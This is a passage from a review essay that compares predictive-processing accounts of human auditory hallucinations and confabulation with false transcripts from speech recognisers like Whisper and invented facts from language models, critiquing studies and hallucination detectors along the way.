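Researchers also use the theory's terms to describe systems that have none of its mechanisms. Luthra (2026), in *A Cortically Inspired Architecture for Modular Perceptual AI*, describes AI hallucinations as by-products of generative inference that persist when predictions dominate weak or ambiguous input, and compares them to dreams and to patients' hallucinations. Luthra also points out that most AI models lack the feedback that lets a brain check its predictions against its senses. As a remedy, Luthra proposes a system of specialised modules that exchange predictions and errors. The paper's experiment tests whether dividing a language model's internal representations into modules makes them more stable, not whether feedback reduces hallucinations.

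Such a description can still lead to a useful test. Luthra cites 2024 work by Favero and colleagues on models that describe images. These models sometimes mention things that are not in the picture, apparently because their knowledge of what usually appears together in text outweighs the image. Giving the image more influence while the model wrote its description reduced these errors. Raising the precision of the sensory evidence would have the same effect in the weighted average. But almost any theory would predict that a model makes fewer mistakes about an image when it gives the image more weight, so only the size of the drop could support the precision account in particular.

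## Words heard or transcribed when nobody spoke

Predictive processing explains hearing a voice in an empty room more directly than it explains any other symptom. In this account, the expectation of speech outweighs the silence. Psychologists have tried to induce this error in healthy volunteers and in people who hear voices, and modellers have reproduced it in simulated agents. Speech recognisers make a similar-looking mistake when they produce sentences for recordings in which nobody speaks.

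### Hearing what one expects

In the White Christmas task, volunteers listen for a song in noise that does not contain it. In *Another white christmas* (2001), 44 students pressed a button whenever they believed they heard Bing Crosby's recording, and 14 (32 per cent) pressed at least once. Drinkwater, Denovan and colleagues report a variant from the parapsychology literature in *Predictors of Hearing Electronic Voice Phenomena in Random Noise*. They asked 107 people to listen for mysterious "electronic voices", and 39 (36 per cent) reported hearing some. Crippen's *Errors or Adaptations?* (2026), a critical review of predictive processing in psychiatry, notes that writers in the field use the song experiment to illustrate how beliefs can override the senses.

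It is weak evidence for that, because a button press may mean only that someone was willing to say they heard the song. *Psychosis proneness, loneliness, and hallucinations in nonclinical individuals* describes a later version with a different song, in which the instructions said that the song might be in the noise below the threshold of hearing. This invites people to press on a vague impression. The students who pressed in 2001 scored higher on a questionnaire about hallucination-like experiences, but a tendency to fantasise predicted the presses better. The researchers suspected that the task picks up a general liking for odd answers. Results on mental imagery conflict. The 2001 study found no difference in the vividness of imagery between those who pressed and those who did not, but *The role of schizotypy, mental imagery, and fantasy proneness in hallucinatory reports* (van de Ven and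 Merckelbach, 2003) found higher imagery scores among those who pressed, in a sample of 111 students.

Signal detection tasks improve on this by mixing trials that contain a faint voice with trials that contain only noise. Suppose noise alone produces an internal signal with mean 0, and noise plus a voice produces one with mean $d'$, both with variance 1. The number $d'$ is the listener's sensitivity. If $O$ is the prior odds that a voice is present, a listener who reports a voice whenever one is more likely than not will do so when the internal signal exceeds

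$$x^{*}=\frac{d'}{2}-\frac{\ln O}{d'} .$$

With $d'=2$ and even odds, the threshold is 1, and the listener reports a voice on 16 per cent of the noise-only trials. If the listener believes a voice is three times as likely to be present as absent, the threshold falls to 0.45 and false alarms rise to 33 per cent. A stronger expectation therefore appears as a response bias towards saying yes. But a listener who believes the odds are even and minds false alarms less could produce the same numbers.

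*Hallucinations and auditory-verbal signal detection studies* (Medcalf-Bell, Moseley and Barkus, 2026) pooled 15 such studies with 1,391 participants. People who hallucinated, or were prone to, had a greater bias towards reporting a voice, by 0.56 standard deviations. The difference was 0.88 among patients and 0.43 among people without a diagnosis. Sensitivity was slightly lower in prone people without a diagnosis (by 0.17), but not in patients who hallucinated. Only five of the studies involved patients, and results varied so much that a new study could plausibly find no difference in bias. The average result fits the idea of strong priors, but this measure of bias cannot separate what people heard from what they were willing to report.

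### Conditioned hallucinations

Powers, Mathys and Corlett (2017), in *Pavlovian conditioning–induced hallucinations result from overweighting of perceptual priors*, tried to separate the two. They recruited 59 people in four groups. Fifteen had a psychotic illness and heard voices, 14 had a similar illness without voices, 15 heard voices daily but had no diagnosed illness, and 15 had neither. Everyone had to detect a tone in white noise while a checkerboard appeared on a screen. At the start, the tone usually came with the checkerboard, at a volume the person could just detect. Over 12 blocks of 30 trials, the experimenters increasingly often made the tone fainter or left it out. A conditioned hallucination was a report of a tone when only the checkerboard had appeared.

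All four groups had some conditioned hallucinations. People who heard voices in daily life, whether or not they were ill, had more of these hallucinations and were more confident about them. The groups differed only when the tone was absent or so faint that people would detect it a quarter of the time, which is when an expectation should matter most. Brain areas that respond to real tones were also more active when people reported an absent tone than when they correctly reported none. This suggests that they heard something rather than merely pressing the button.

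The researchers then fitted the hierarchical Gaussian filter to each person's answers, with an added parameter $\nu$ for the weight of the prior relative to the evidence. In the notation of the weighted average, $\nu$ corresponds to $\pi_p/\pi_s$, and the gain is $1/(1+\nu)$. If the checkerboard leads someone to expect a tone with probability 0.8, and the silence counts as evidence of 0, the person's estimate falls to 0.4 with $\nu=1$ but only to 0.6 with $\nu=3$. The fitted $\nu$ was higher in people who heard voices, whether or not they had an illness. The parameter for randomness in their decisions did not differ, so within this model the difference lies in perception.

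The paper's title attributes the effect to priors, but $\nu$ is a ratio, so it also rises if the sensory evidence is less precise. Powers and colleagues found that the people who heard voices were less sensitive to the tone, which would fit that alternative. The experiment is good evidence that the balance between expectation and sensory evidence differs in people who hear voices, but weaker evidence about which of the two has changed.

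Later studies mostly support the main result. *Modeling perception and behavior in individuals at clinical high risk for psychosis* reports the same pattern in people at high risk of psychosis. The weight they gave the prior in the tone task also predicted how well they detected sine-wave speech, stripped-down recordings of speech that most listeners at first hear as whistles. But this correlation disappeared in a rank-based test, so a few individuals may have produced it.

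The largest of these studies, *Individual threat-relevance accelerates belief-updating in conditioned hallucinations* (Martin, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), tested preregistered hypotheses in an online experiment with 447 people. It replaced the checkerboard with pictures of spiders or flowers. People more prone to hallucinations reported hearing absent tones more often and with more confidence, and they had a higher $\nu$. The effects were small. A one-standard-deviation increase in proneness went with an increase of about an eighth of a standard deviation in $\nu$. The researchers had also predicted that the threat from a spider would either strengthen or weaken conditioned hallucinations, but overall it did neither.

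### Unclear speech and poor hearing

Batkovskyte, Subramaniam and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Proneness is Linked to Over-Reliance on Internal Priors for Noisy Speech*, separately varied how clear the speech was and what the listener expected to hear. In their second experiment, with 98 people in the analysis, the expectation came from either a written word on the screen or the listener's own guess after hearing a very unclear recording. The listener then heard a word five times, each time more clearly. Each kind of expectation was right about half the time. To achieve this for the guesses, the software sometimes synthesised the word the listener had typed and played it back.

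As the speech became clearer, people abandoned wrong expectations, as the weighted average predicts. They kept their own guesses longer than they kept expectations from written words, and this difference was larger in people who were more prone to hallucinations. These people also identified words less accurately after a correct written word. A single number for how strongly someone weights priors, such as $\nu$, would not capture the difference between guesses and written words, because the weight depended on where the prior came from. Batkovskyte and colleagues suggest that the source of the prior may also explain why, in earlier work, expectations supplied from outside affected hallucination-prone people's hearing no more than other people's.

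Their first experiment, with 92 people, fits the simple account less well. Listeners had to tell distorted words from sounds that resembled speech but contained no intelligible word. The more hallucination-prone half was more biased towards reporting a word. According to the threshold formula above, a given difference in expectation should matter less as speech becomes clearer and $d'$ grows, but the difference in bias was about the same at all five levels of clarity. Prone listeners were also worse at telling the two kinds of sound apart, mainly when the sounds were clearest. Listeners heard each word at increasing levels of clarity, so early guesses may have influenced later answers. Even so, a fixed difference in priors does not explain these results on its own.

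Weak auditory input is also associated with hallucinations outside the laboratory. In *Does ChatGPT need a psychiatrist?*, de Boer, Ciampelli and colleagues (2026) cite a finding that the odds of auditory hallucinations rise by 2% with each decibel of hearing loss in the better ear. Compounded over 30 decibels, this would make the odds about 1.8 times as high.

The association between hearing loss and hearing voices supports predictive processing only with an extra assumption. Lowering sensory precision moves the brain's estimate towards its prior, which in an empty room should be silence. Hearing loss should therefore produce voices only if some part of the system already expects them. *Hallucinations at the interface of philosophy and the empirical sciences* (Dolcini, 2025) describes an older explanation that doesn't need this assumption, in which sensory circuits that lose their input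 become overexcitable and generate their own activity. The rest of the brain then receives a false signal and could be weighting it correctly. The association is compatible with both explanations.

### Simulated agents that hallucinate

Simulations suggest one possible source for the expectation of a voice. The simulated agents compute the theory's equations, so precision is a number the modeller can change.

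In 2013 Rick Adams and colleagues simulated the perception of birdsong with a hierarchical predictive coding model. According to *Active Inference and Auditory Hallucinations* (Benrimoh, Parr and colleagues, 2018), the model perceived a missing part of an expected song only if the researchers had reduced its sensory precision. The prior was the expected sequence of sounds, and the model's only task was to listen.

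Benrimoh and colleagues built an agent that takes turns in a simple conversation. Its environment alternates between sound and silence. At each step the agent has to infer whether it is listening to a voice and whether it is speaking itself. It has two sources of evidence, hearing and the sensation of its own speech movements. A policy is a whole sequence of speaking and listening, and the agent also has to infer which policy it is following. Its belief about the state $s_\tau$ at time $\tau$ is an average over policies,

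$$Q(s_\tau)=\sum_\pi Q(s_\tau\mid\pi)\,Q(\pi).$$

If every likely policy has the agent listening at the third step, the agent expects a voice at that step before it has heard anything. The sensory precision, $\zeta$, determines how much the actual sound or silence can correct this expectation.

To illustrate the correction with invented numbers, suppose that under the policy a voice has a probability of 0.9, and the agent then registers silence. If the agent treats its hearing as 99 per cent reliable, the probability of a voice falls to 0.08. It falls to 0.5 at 90 per cent reliability, and only to 0.86 at 60 per cent. The simulations showed the same pattern. With $\zeta$ at 0.7 the agent recognised the silence, at 0.525 it was unsure, and at 0.3 it was confident that it was listening to a voice.

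In the most informative simulation, the researchers started with an agent that had six policies and did not hallucinate, even at low precision. They deleted the policy it had inferred and ran it again with low precision:

1. At the second step, the agent correctly inferred that it was speaking, because the signals from its speech movements were still precise.
2. At the third step, it was no longer speaking. Only two of the remaining policies fitted this sequence, and both had the agent listening to a voice at that moment.
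3. The environment was silent, but the agent's hearing was too imprecise to contradict the policies, so it inferred a voice.

The same agent with five policies did not hallucinate when its sensory precision was normal. Increasing the agent's confidence in its policies could cause additional hallucinations, but only when sensory precision was already low, and only with a few sets of policies.

The researchers built much of this into the model by setting the precision by hand, choosing the policies and preventing the agent from speaking and listening at once. They also defined listening as a state in which a voice is present, so an agent that decided to listen expected to hear someone. People often listen to find out whether anyone is there, and an agent that could do this might hallucinate less.

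Low precision produced a false voice only in combination with certain policies, and the policies determined when the voice occurred. This need for both faults was less obvious in advance. In several simulations, the agent also missed real sounds. This agrees with an earlier experiment by Hoffman and McGlashan, in which patients who hallucinated missed more words than patients who did not.

The simulation represents a voice only as present or absent, without words, so it cannot explain what voices say or why they are so often hostile. Benrimoh and colleagues did not fit it to patients' behaviour. They present it as one of several ways hallucinations could arise, and add that it may not apply to people who are losing their hearing, whose priors may be normal. It also differs from theories in which patients mistake their own inner speech for someone else's. The simulation shows that the equations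 can produce a false percept from a plan to listen and poor evidence. Experiments like the one by Powers and colleagues are needed to test whether this happens in people.

### Speech recognisers that write unspoken words

Whisper, which OpenAI released in 2022, learned to transcribe speech from 680,000 hours of recordings. It encodes a recording as numbers, then writes the transcript one token at a time, basing each token on the sound and the tokens already written. An invented word can therefore lead to more invented words, and *Calm-Whisper* (2025) notes that this feedback makes the problem worse.

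The best-known evidence comes from a 2024 study by Koenecke and colleagues of more than 13,000 clips from AphasiaBank, an archive of speech by people with and without the language disorder aphasia. *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination* (2026) recounts that about 1 per cent of Whisper's transcripts contained whole phrases or sentences that nobody had said. Of these, 38 per cent were explicitly harmful, for example because they described violence, invented associations or implied false authority. *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (2026) reports that the errors were more common in recordings with long pauses or weak voices.

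Researchers have since tested speech recognisers on recordings without speech, for which the correct transcript is empty. In *Investigation of Whisper ASR Hallucinations Induced by Non-Speech Audio* (2025), Barański and colleagues found that Whisper large-v3 produced text for 40.3 per cent of a varied set of such recordings. The rate varied with recording length, so this figure is not a general error rate for Whisper.

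Newer recognisers have the same fault. *Whisper-Aware LLM* (2026), a paper on recognising whispered speech, also tested recent systems on noise. Qwen3-ASR and Seed-ASR each wrote text for 25.2 per cent of the files, and FunASR did so for 29.3 per cent. The fault also occurs when people are talking. For *HALAS* (2026), human annotators checked seven leading recognisers' transcripts of company earnings calls. All seven hallucinated, and their invented phrases overlapped. This suggests that the phrases come from something the systems share, perhaps similar training text, rather than from one system's design.

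Several fixes work, at least on the sounds their designers tested:

- A separate program can detect whether anyone is speaking and remove the other parts of the recording before the recogniser receives them.
- Developers can train the recogniser further on noise paired with empty transcripts. *Calm-Whisper* did this for only a few attention heads, the components that determine which parts of the input influence each token. Hallucinations on non-speech sounds fell by more than 80 per cent, with no loss of accuracy on speech.
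- Researchers can alter the recogniser's internal activity while it runs, without further training. In the experiments in *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders* (2026), one form of this method, called steering, reduced hallucinations on every set of non-speech sounds and in both versions of Whisper, but at some cost to the transcription of real speech.
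- The system in *Whisper-Aware LLM* learns to estimate how uncertain the signal is, and wrote text for only 4.5 per cent of the noise files. This is the fix that most resembles a correction of precision. However, its designers attribute most of the improvement to a general instruction that guides the part of the system that writes the text.

Removing the silent parts of a recording can't identify why a recogniser transcribes words nobody spoke, because it doesn't change the recogniser. Training on noise with empty transcripts is hard to interpret, since the recogniser could learn to assign silence a higher prior probability, to give more weight to the sound, or simply to output nothing for a certain kind of noise. Only giving more weight to the sound would be a change in precision.

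### The case for a formal bridge

De Boer, Ciampelli and colleagues argue that the resemblance between hallucinated voices and false transcripts is more than a coincidence, because predictive processing provides a "formal bridge" between the two. In their view, when the sound is poor or missing, Whisper relies mainly on patterns it learned in training and writes words that the sound does not support, much as a person hallucinates when prior expectations are given too much weight.

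De Boer and colleagues list several more parallels. Whisper's invented sentences are often violent or offensive, and the voices patients hear are often hostile. Both tend to be repetitive. Whisper sometimes switches into another language, and bilingual people can hear voices in either of their languages. Both kinds of error become more likely when the signal is weak.

Most of these parallels have separate explanations. De Boer and colleagues themselves attribute the harmful content and repetition in Whisper's output to its training data, not to anything like fear or a sense of threat. Repetition could also occur because each token feeds into the next, a process with no counterpart in the precision account. The effect of a weak signal is the most relevant parallel, but nearly every theory of perception predicts more mistakes when the evidence is poor.

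They also concede that Whisper implements neither Bayesian inference nor free-energy minimisation, and that the mechanisms differ fundamentally. They describe what the two share as the "computational logic of prediction under uncertainty". This is hard to reconcile with a formal bridge, which would need to match the terms of one system's equations with those of the other. (A table in the same article nonetheless lists predictive coding among the mechanisms behind recognisers' hallucinations.) The prior, sensory precision and belief are identifiable in Benrimoh's agent, but nobody has yet identified the corresponding quantities in Whisper.

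Their thesis does have a defensible core. Developers train a recogniser to reduce its surprise at the correct transcript $w$, given the audio $a$. The lowest possible average surprise belongs to a system that assigns each transcript its true probability in the training data, which by Bayes' theorem is

$$p(w\mid a)\;\propto\; p(a\mid w)\,p(w).$$

A well-trained speech recogniser should therefore approximate combining a prior over sentences with the evidence of the sound, even though it has no separate component for either. Older recognisers had a separate language model and acoustic model, and engineers could adjust their relative weights by hand. At Marr's computational level, people and recognisers share a problem, and a good solution has to use both expectation and evidence. This makes it reasonable to look for a common mechanism, but it doesn't show that there is one.

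The approximation is also least reliable where the hallucinations occur. Training encourages accurate probabilities for sounds like those in the training data, but does little to ensure accuracy for other sounds. Even on familiar sounds, an invented sentence need not come from an overly strong prior. Suppose many training recordings ended with music and a subtitle thanking the audience. Writing that subtitle when similar music plays would then be the correct inference from the training data. The music would be evidence for the phrase, much as the checkerboard was evidence for the tone in the conditioning experiment. The error would come from what the system had learned rather than from how it weighed the evidence.

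*Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* reports that the text Whisper wrote for non-speech sounds included subtitle-like phrases, markers for applause and words that imitate animal noises. If Whisper wrote the applause markers for recordings of applause and the animal noises for recordings of animals, the sound determined that output. These transcripts would still count as hallucinations in a test that requires an empty transcript.

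### How to test for precision weighting

A better test would vary the noise and the prior independently. An experimenter could create a series of sounds that gradually change from "coat" into "goat". Let $s$ be the position in the series, from 0 for a clear "coat" to 1 for a clear "goat". If the recogniser combined a prior with Gaussian evidence of precision $\pi_s$, then

$$\ln\frac{p(\text{goat})}{p(\text{coat})}=\ln O+\pi_s\left(s-\tfrac12\right),$$

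where $O$ is the odds of "goat" before the sound arrives. Researchers can read the left-hand side directly from the probabilities that the recogniser assigns to the two words. They can change $O$ through the preceding text, which Whisper accepts as context, and change $\pi_s$ by adding noise.

The equation is a straight line when plotted against $s$. Context about a farm should raise the line without changing its slope, and noise should make it flatter. The two words are equally likely at $s = \tfrac12-\ln O/\pi_s$. If the context makes "goat" three times as likely as "coat", this point moves from 0.5 to 0.39 when the precision is 10, and to 0.28 when it is 5. Halving the precision should therefore double this shift. A recogniser that only made more mistakes in noise would not show this pattern.

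Researchers could apply the same method to silence by giving a recogniser a silent recording after different pieces of text. They could then measure whether it invents a reply more often after a lively conversation than after the end of a speech. If it writes the same stock phrase whatever the text, an overly strong expectation about the conversation cannot be the reason.

Even the right pattern would not prove that the recogniser represents precision. Noise makes a recording less informative, and a system could learn to respond appropriately without an internal quantity that stands for reliability. To test for one, researchers would have to find activity inside the network that tracks the noise level, then change it while playing the same recording. If that activity works as a precision, raising it should make the line steeper and leave the effect of the context, $\ln O$, unchanged. A component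 that only suppresses output would also reduce hallucinations in silence, but there would be no reason to expect it to change the slope. The steering experiments on Whisper show that such interventions are feasible, though they were designed to reduce errors, not to identify a precision. *Measuring Local Acoustic Contribution in Speech LLMs via Word-Span Counterfactual Interventions* (2026) addresses the related question of how much speech models rely on the sound of individual words.

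People could take almost the same test. Batkovskyte and colleagues have already varied the clarity of words and the listener's expectations in one experiment, and researchers could give a recogniser the same recordings with the written words as context. If precision weighting explains both kinds of error, lowering the precision inside the recogniser should make its answers change with clarity and context as hallucination-prone listeners' answers do. The recogniser should also reproduce the results that the simple account did not predict, such as a bias towards hearing words that stays the same as speech becomes clearer.

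## Invented memories and invented facts

De Boer and colleagues call a language model's inventions confabulations and reserve "hallucination" for speech recognisers. Their reason is that a speech recogniser works from a recording, even if nobody speaks in it, whereas a language model answering a question about a court case may have only the question and what its weights encode. Confabulation is usually described as filling a gap in memory with a plausible story. This describes some language model errors well, but it leaves out much of what happens in patients.

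### Confabulation after brain damage

*Observations on the Clinical Features of the Wernicke–Korsakoff Syndrome* (Kopelman, 2023) describes C, a 61-year-old man with Korsakoff's syndrome, a severe memory disorder caused by a lack of thiamine (vitamin B1), in his case after years of heavy drinking. It was the early 2000s, but C gave the year as 1976 and his age as 42. He said he had been working the year before as an aircraft technician, a job he had held 30 years earlier. He also said his brother had emigrated, although the brother visited him every week. C's general intelligence was largely intact. In an interview about his own life, he scored full marks for facts from his childhood and zero for recent ones.

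C's false statements reused parts of his real life, as confabulations typically do. Dalla Barba and La Corte (2015) write in *A neurophenomenological model for the role of the hippocampus in temporal consciousness* that most confabulations are habits or repeated events that the patient mistakes for one particular event. In their group's studies, less than 5 per cent of confabulations were bizarre or implausible, so a listener who does not know the patient has little chance of noticing them. One man waiting for a brain scan told the radiologist that he had come to the hospital with a friend who needed treatment. The friend did not exist, but the radiologist suspected nothing.

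Confabulation can also follow a burst aneurysm, encephalitis or a head injury, and it occurs in dementia. *Confabulations in Cases of Dementia* notes that it is rarer in Alzheimer's disease than in frontotemporal dementia. *False Memory in Alzheimer's Disease* gives the example of a patient who claims to have spent the weekend at a friend's house, when she had been in hospital the whole time.

The oldest explanation of confabulation is that patients make things up to cover gaps in their memory. Dalla Barba and La Corte reject it because most patients who confabulate about other things say they don't know, as healthy people do, when asked questions that almost nobody could answer, such as what they did on 13 March 1985. But C gave five invented answers to such questions about his own life, while healthy people gave two on average. However, a patient with frontal brain damage, whom Kopelman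 classes as non-confabulating, also gave five. A readiness to answer such questions may therefore be partly separate from confabulation, although it is the part of these patients' behaviour that most resembles what language models do.

Schnider (2013), in *Orbitofrontal Reality Filtering*, accepts that gap-filling explains some false statements patients make in conversation. But gap-filling does not explain why some patients act on their false beliefs. One of Schnider's patients, a retired psychiatrist, repeatedly walked out of her therapy sessions because she was convinced she had to see patients of her own.

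### Why memory loss is not enough

Predictive processing accounts for invented memories by treating remembering as a combination of a stored trace and expectations about what usually happens. When the trace is weak, the memory moves towards the expectation. Healthy people make small errors of this kind. In *Seeing Ɔ, remembering C* (2023), people who had just seen a pseudo-letter, such as a reversed C, often remembered the real letter. The opposite mistake was much rarer. The researchers attribute the difference to a lifetime of reading, which gives people strong expectations of real letters and none of reversed ones.

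The same account would suggest that C's memory trace of last year had faded and his habits from the 1970s had taken its place. But a weak trace is not sufficient for confabulation, just as hearing loss alone does not explain hearing voices, because many people with severe memory loss do not confabulate. Schnider compared confabulating patients with others whose memory was just as poor but who did not confuse the past with the present. Dalla Barba and La Corte go further, claiming that patients whose hippocampus is completely destroyed on both sides never confabulate, though Schnider disputes this.

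Most researchers think confabulation also involves a failure to check what memory produces. Some think the failure is in judging where a memory came from, and others think it is in testing whether the memory's content is plausible. Schnider proposes a simpler check that happens earlier, called reality filtering, which marks thoughts that have nothing to do with the present situation.

The test for reality confusion uses a long series of pictures. In the first run, people indicate when a picture repeats, which they can tell because it looks familiar. In the second run, they see the same pictures and indicate only repetitions within that run. Every picture now looks familiar, so they must sense whether they have already seen it in this run or only in the earlier one. Healthy people find this easy, and patients with memory loss who do not confabulate perform as well as they did in the first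 run. Patients who confuse reality make many more false positives in the second run. Individual patients stopped confabulating as their performance on the test recovered.

Schnider links the filter to a basic form of learning in which an animal stops expecting something that no longer happens. Patients had to predict which of two faces would have a target on its nose. Those who confused reality learned the rule as well as other patients with memory loss, but they had more trouble switching to the other face after the target failed to appear. The psychiatrist had the same trouble giving up her expectation of patients who were never there.

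This explanation is closer to predictive processing than gap-filling is. When an expected event does not happen, the resulting prediction error should change the belief. The patients behave as if this error were missing or had almost no weight. Schnider favours a missing error, because some cells in the damaged area, the orbitofrontal cortex just above the eyes, fire when an expected reward does not arrive. Behaviour alone cannot show which is right, because the belief stays the same whether the error is zero or its weight is zero.

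Dalla Barba and La Corte question the proposal because brain activity in healthy people shows the filter working within 200 to 300 milliseconds, and they doubt that anyone could verify a memory of last night's dinner that quickly. They also object that the picture test covers only minutes, whereas patients confabulate about events from much longer ago. Schnider concedes that only a minority of people with damage in this area develop the disorder, and that the test does not predict other forms of confabulation.

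When a language model invents a court case in a single answer, no expected event has failed to occur, so its situation differs from the psychiatrist's. A closer parallel would be an agent that searches a legal database for the case, finds nothing and cites the case anyway. Researchers could give such an agent a version of the faces test and count how many failed searches it takes before the agent drops the citation.

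### The document against the weights

Most comparisons of human and machine confabulation are made in general terms. Barros (2025), in *I Think, Therefore I Hallucinate*, argues that brains and language models both predict from incomplete information, and that making things up may be inherent in any advanced intelligence. The argument is based on published literature rather than an experiment. Lamba, Tiwari and Gaur (2026), in *Hallucinations in LLMs*, mention confabulation only as an analogy to help explain the models' errors.

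A more specific claim is that when a user gives a language model a document and asks a question about it, the model may answer from what its weights encode rather than from the document. In predictive processing terms, the weights supply the prior and the document is the evidence. A researcher can test this claim by removing the document and seeing whether the answer changes.

Bhatt (2026), in *Predictive Coding and Information Bottleneck for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, builds a detector on this idea. It takes a question $Q$, a document $C$ and an answer $A$, and estimates whether the document supports the answer. Its main signal is "uptake",

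$$U = D\big[P(A\mid Q,C)\,\|\,P(A\mid Q)\big],$$

which is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the model's probabilities for the answer with the document and without it. Bhatt reasons that a factual answer should depend heavily on the document, while an invented one would have been just as likely without it.

Three further signals accompany uptake:

- Stress measures how much a second model's verdict on a claim changes when the detector rewords the claim.
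- Conflict measures whether a reworded claim contradicts the original answer.
- Rationalization measures how many words several separately generated explanations of a claim have in common.

Bhatt tested the detector on 200 items from HaluBench, a collection of questions, documents and answers, half of them with invented answers. Bhatt measured performance by AUROC, the probability that the detector gives a randomly chosen invented answer a higher risk score than a randomly chosen factual one. Guessing would score 0.5. Averaging the signals scored 0.48, and a fixed formula that combined them without training on labelled examples scored 0.80. The best trained version, which added three signals derived from the original ones, scored 0.87.

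These figures are uncertain. With 100 items of each kind, a score of 0.80 has a standard error of about 0.03. The trained versions used 200 examples, and Bhatt does not describe a separate test set, so their scores may partly reflect memorised examples. Bhatt also compares the 0.87 score with a much larger detector's accuracy of 87.4 per cent, but the two figures are different measures based on different numbers of items.

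The rationalization signal did not help identify inventions. Bhatt concludes that a model can give consistent reasons for a false claim, although counting shared words is a crude measure of consistency. Neurologists have the same problem, since a patient's coherent story does not show that the events took place.

### A belief update is not a prediction error

Uptake measures the size of a belief update, which depends on both the prediction error and the weight the system gives it. Bhatt calls uptake "the prediction error", a label that leaves out the weight.

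In the earlier example, with a prior of 0 and a reading of 10, the prediction error is 10 whatever the precisions are, but the divergence between the new belief and the old one depends on them. If the prior has a precision of 4 and the reading a precision of 1, the belief moves to 2 and the divergence is 8.0. With the precisions swapped, the belief moves to 8 and the divergence is 32.4. The two quantities differ most in the case that matters here, when a model reads a surprising document and ignores it, because the prediction error is large and there is almost no uptake. One could measure the error by computing how improbable the document was given the question, $-\ln P(C\mid Q)$, but the detector does not do this.

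The size of an update also does not reliably show whether an answer is true. Suppose there are two possible answers and the document raises the probability of the right one from 0.2 to 0.9. Uptake is then 1.15. If the model already gave the right answer a probability of 0.9 and the document raises it to 0.95, uptake is only 0.02, though the answer is just as correct. If the model misreads the document and raises the probability of the wrong answer from 0.2 to 0.9, uptake is again 1.15. Bhatt is inconsistent on this point, expecting factual answers to show high divergence in one passage and to need only minimal divergence in another.

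In practice, the detector approximates uptake by subtracting the answer's log-probability without the document from its log-probability with the document. This works better than the definition suggests, because the sign shows whether the document made the answer more or less likely. The difference is 1.50 when the answer's probability rises from 0.2 to 0.9, and −2.08 when it falls from 0.8 to 0.1. But this is a standard statistic, pointwise mutual information, and anyone checking whether an answer depends on a document could arrive at it without a theory of the brain.

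It is hard to say what predictive coding contributed beyond that, because Bhatt reports no score for uptake alone. The signal ranked most useful in the trained models was a version of uptake that gives more weight to names and numbers, which suggests that the comparison with and without the document accounts for much of the detector's performance. Stress and conflict come from a different theory, about how much a good representation should compress its input. The "context adherence" signal is stress inverted and multiplied by a factor for the document's length. The detector has no term for precision, so it doesn't test the psychiatric account, which predicts that a model should update more on a reliable document than on an unreliable one that contains the same claim.

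HaluBench also supplies the answers, so the detector measures how one model rates an answer it did not write. This cannot establish how the system that wrote the answer weighed the document. A detector can be useful without that information, but an explanation of confabulation requires it.

### Errors about facts that a model can state

Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, give a different account of how training can override a prompt. They suggest that a prompt activates several learned associations, and that the model follows the one that appeared most often in training, even if the prompt rules it out. For example, a question might describe a physicist who did not formulate special relativity and offer a choice between Enrico Fermi and Albert Einstein. Training data links Einstein with relativity so often that a model may choose him despite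 the "not".

Their mathematics treats the choice as a competition between a shortcut $s$ and the correct association $c$. If both lead to their answers equally reliably, the odds of a wrong answer are roughly

$$\frac{P(\text{wrong}\mid\text{prompt})}{P(\text{right}\mid\text{prompt})}\approx\frac{\pi_s}{\pi_c},$$

where $\pi_s$ and $\pi_c$ stand for how often each association occurred in training. If the shortcut was nine times as common, the model would favour the wrong answer by nine to one. To reach this result, Hu and colleagues assume that the prompt does not change the relative plausibility of the two associations. This amounts to setting the gain to zero, so the theorem starts from the neglect of evidence that it is supposed to explain. They also describe a looser version in which the prompt has a limited effect. If it favours the right answer by a factor of five, a ninefold advantage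 for the shortcut still leaves the wrong answer ahead by nine to five.

The experiments are more informative than the theorem. In 2,925 questions, models chose which of two similar scientists matched a description, with one decisive fact separating the two. The researchers tested models from four families, each at two levels of reasoning effort. Given only the names, the models chose wrongly on 2.5 to 37.2 per cent of the questions. When the prompt included profiles of both scientists, no model was wrong on more than 3.4 per cent, and six of the eight settings produced no errors.

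Hu and colleagues also asked about the decisive facts separately. Claude Sonnet 4.6, at low effort, answered both questions correctly for 76 per cent of the pairs, but still chose the wrong scientist in 19 per cent of those cases. Across the eight settings, 36 to 80 per cent of the errors concerned facts the model could state when asked directly. These errors are more like C's and are not gap-filling, because the information the model produced was real but did not apply to the question.

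The results do not show that frequency in training causes the errors. The researchers had no access to the training data, so they used the scientists' Wikipedia pages to estimate fame. If models simply preferred the more common name, they should err more often when the wrong scientist is the more famous one, but they erred less often in every setting. Hu and colleagues respond that the bias must concern specific associations, such as that between a scientist and an award. This is possible, but it leaves no measured frequency to test the theory against. Training frequency alone also cannot explain why Claude's error rate fell from 23.9 to 6.2 per cent at high reasoning effort, since its training data were the same in both conditions.

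The near-perfect scores with profiles are also evidence against the idea that language models generally neglect documents. These models followed the text when it stated the relevant facts plainly. They did worse on 500 everyday questions in which the prompt contained the decisive constraint but the model had to work out what followed from it, with error rates from 3.6 to 36.4 per cent. A well-known question of this type is whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away. Many models recommend walking, even though the car has to be there to be washed. Such mistakes may come from a prior in favour of walking short distances or from a failure to reason about the purpose of the trip, and the error rates do not show which.

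### Why models guess

A model can also invent a fact while weighing its information correctly. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025), researchers from OpenAI and Georgia Tech argue that such errors follow from ordinary statistics and persist because of how developers test their models.

"Why Language Models Hallucinate" bases its argument about training on the idea that producing a valid statement is at least as hard as recognising one. The paper describes a test in which half the statements are true and half are random errors, and a language model classifies a statement as true if it gives it a high enough probability. It proves that the model's rate of false output is at least about twice its error rate on this test, provided that its probabilities are well calibrated and there are many more ways to be wrong than right. A birthday, for example, has one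 right date and 364 wrong ones.

Some facts, such as birthdays, follow no pattern, so a model can learn them only from text that states them. A method that goes back to Alan Turing estimates how many such facts are missing from a sample by counting those that appear exactly once. If a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, a model that has had only this training should get at least a fifth of birthdays wrong, even if the text contains no errors. A system could avoid inventing facts by answering "I don't know" to everything outside a fixed list, but its output would then no longer match the distribution of the text, and this stage of training rewards that match.

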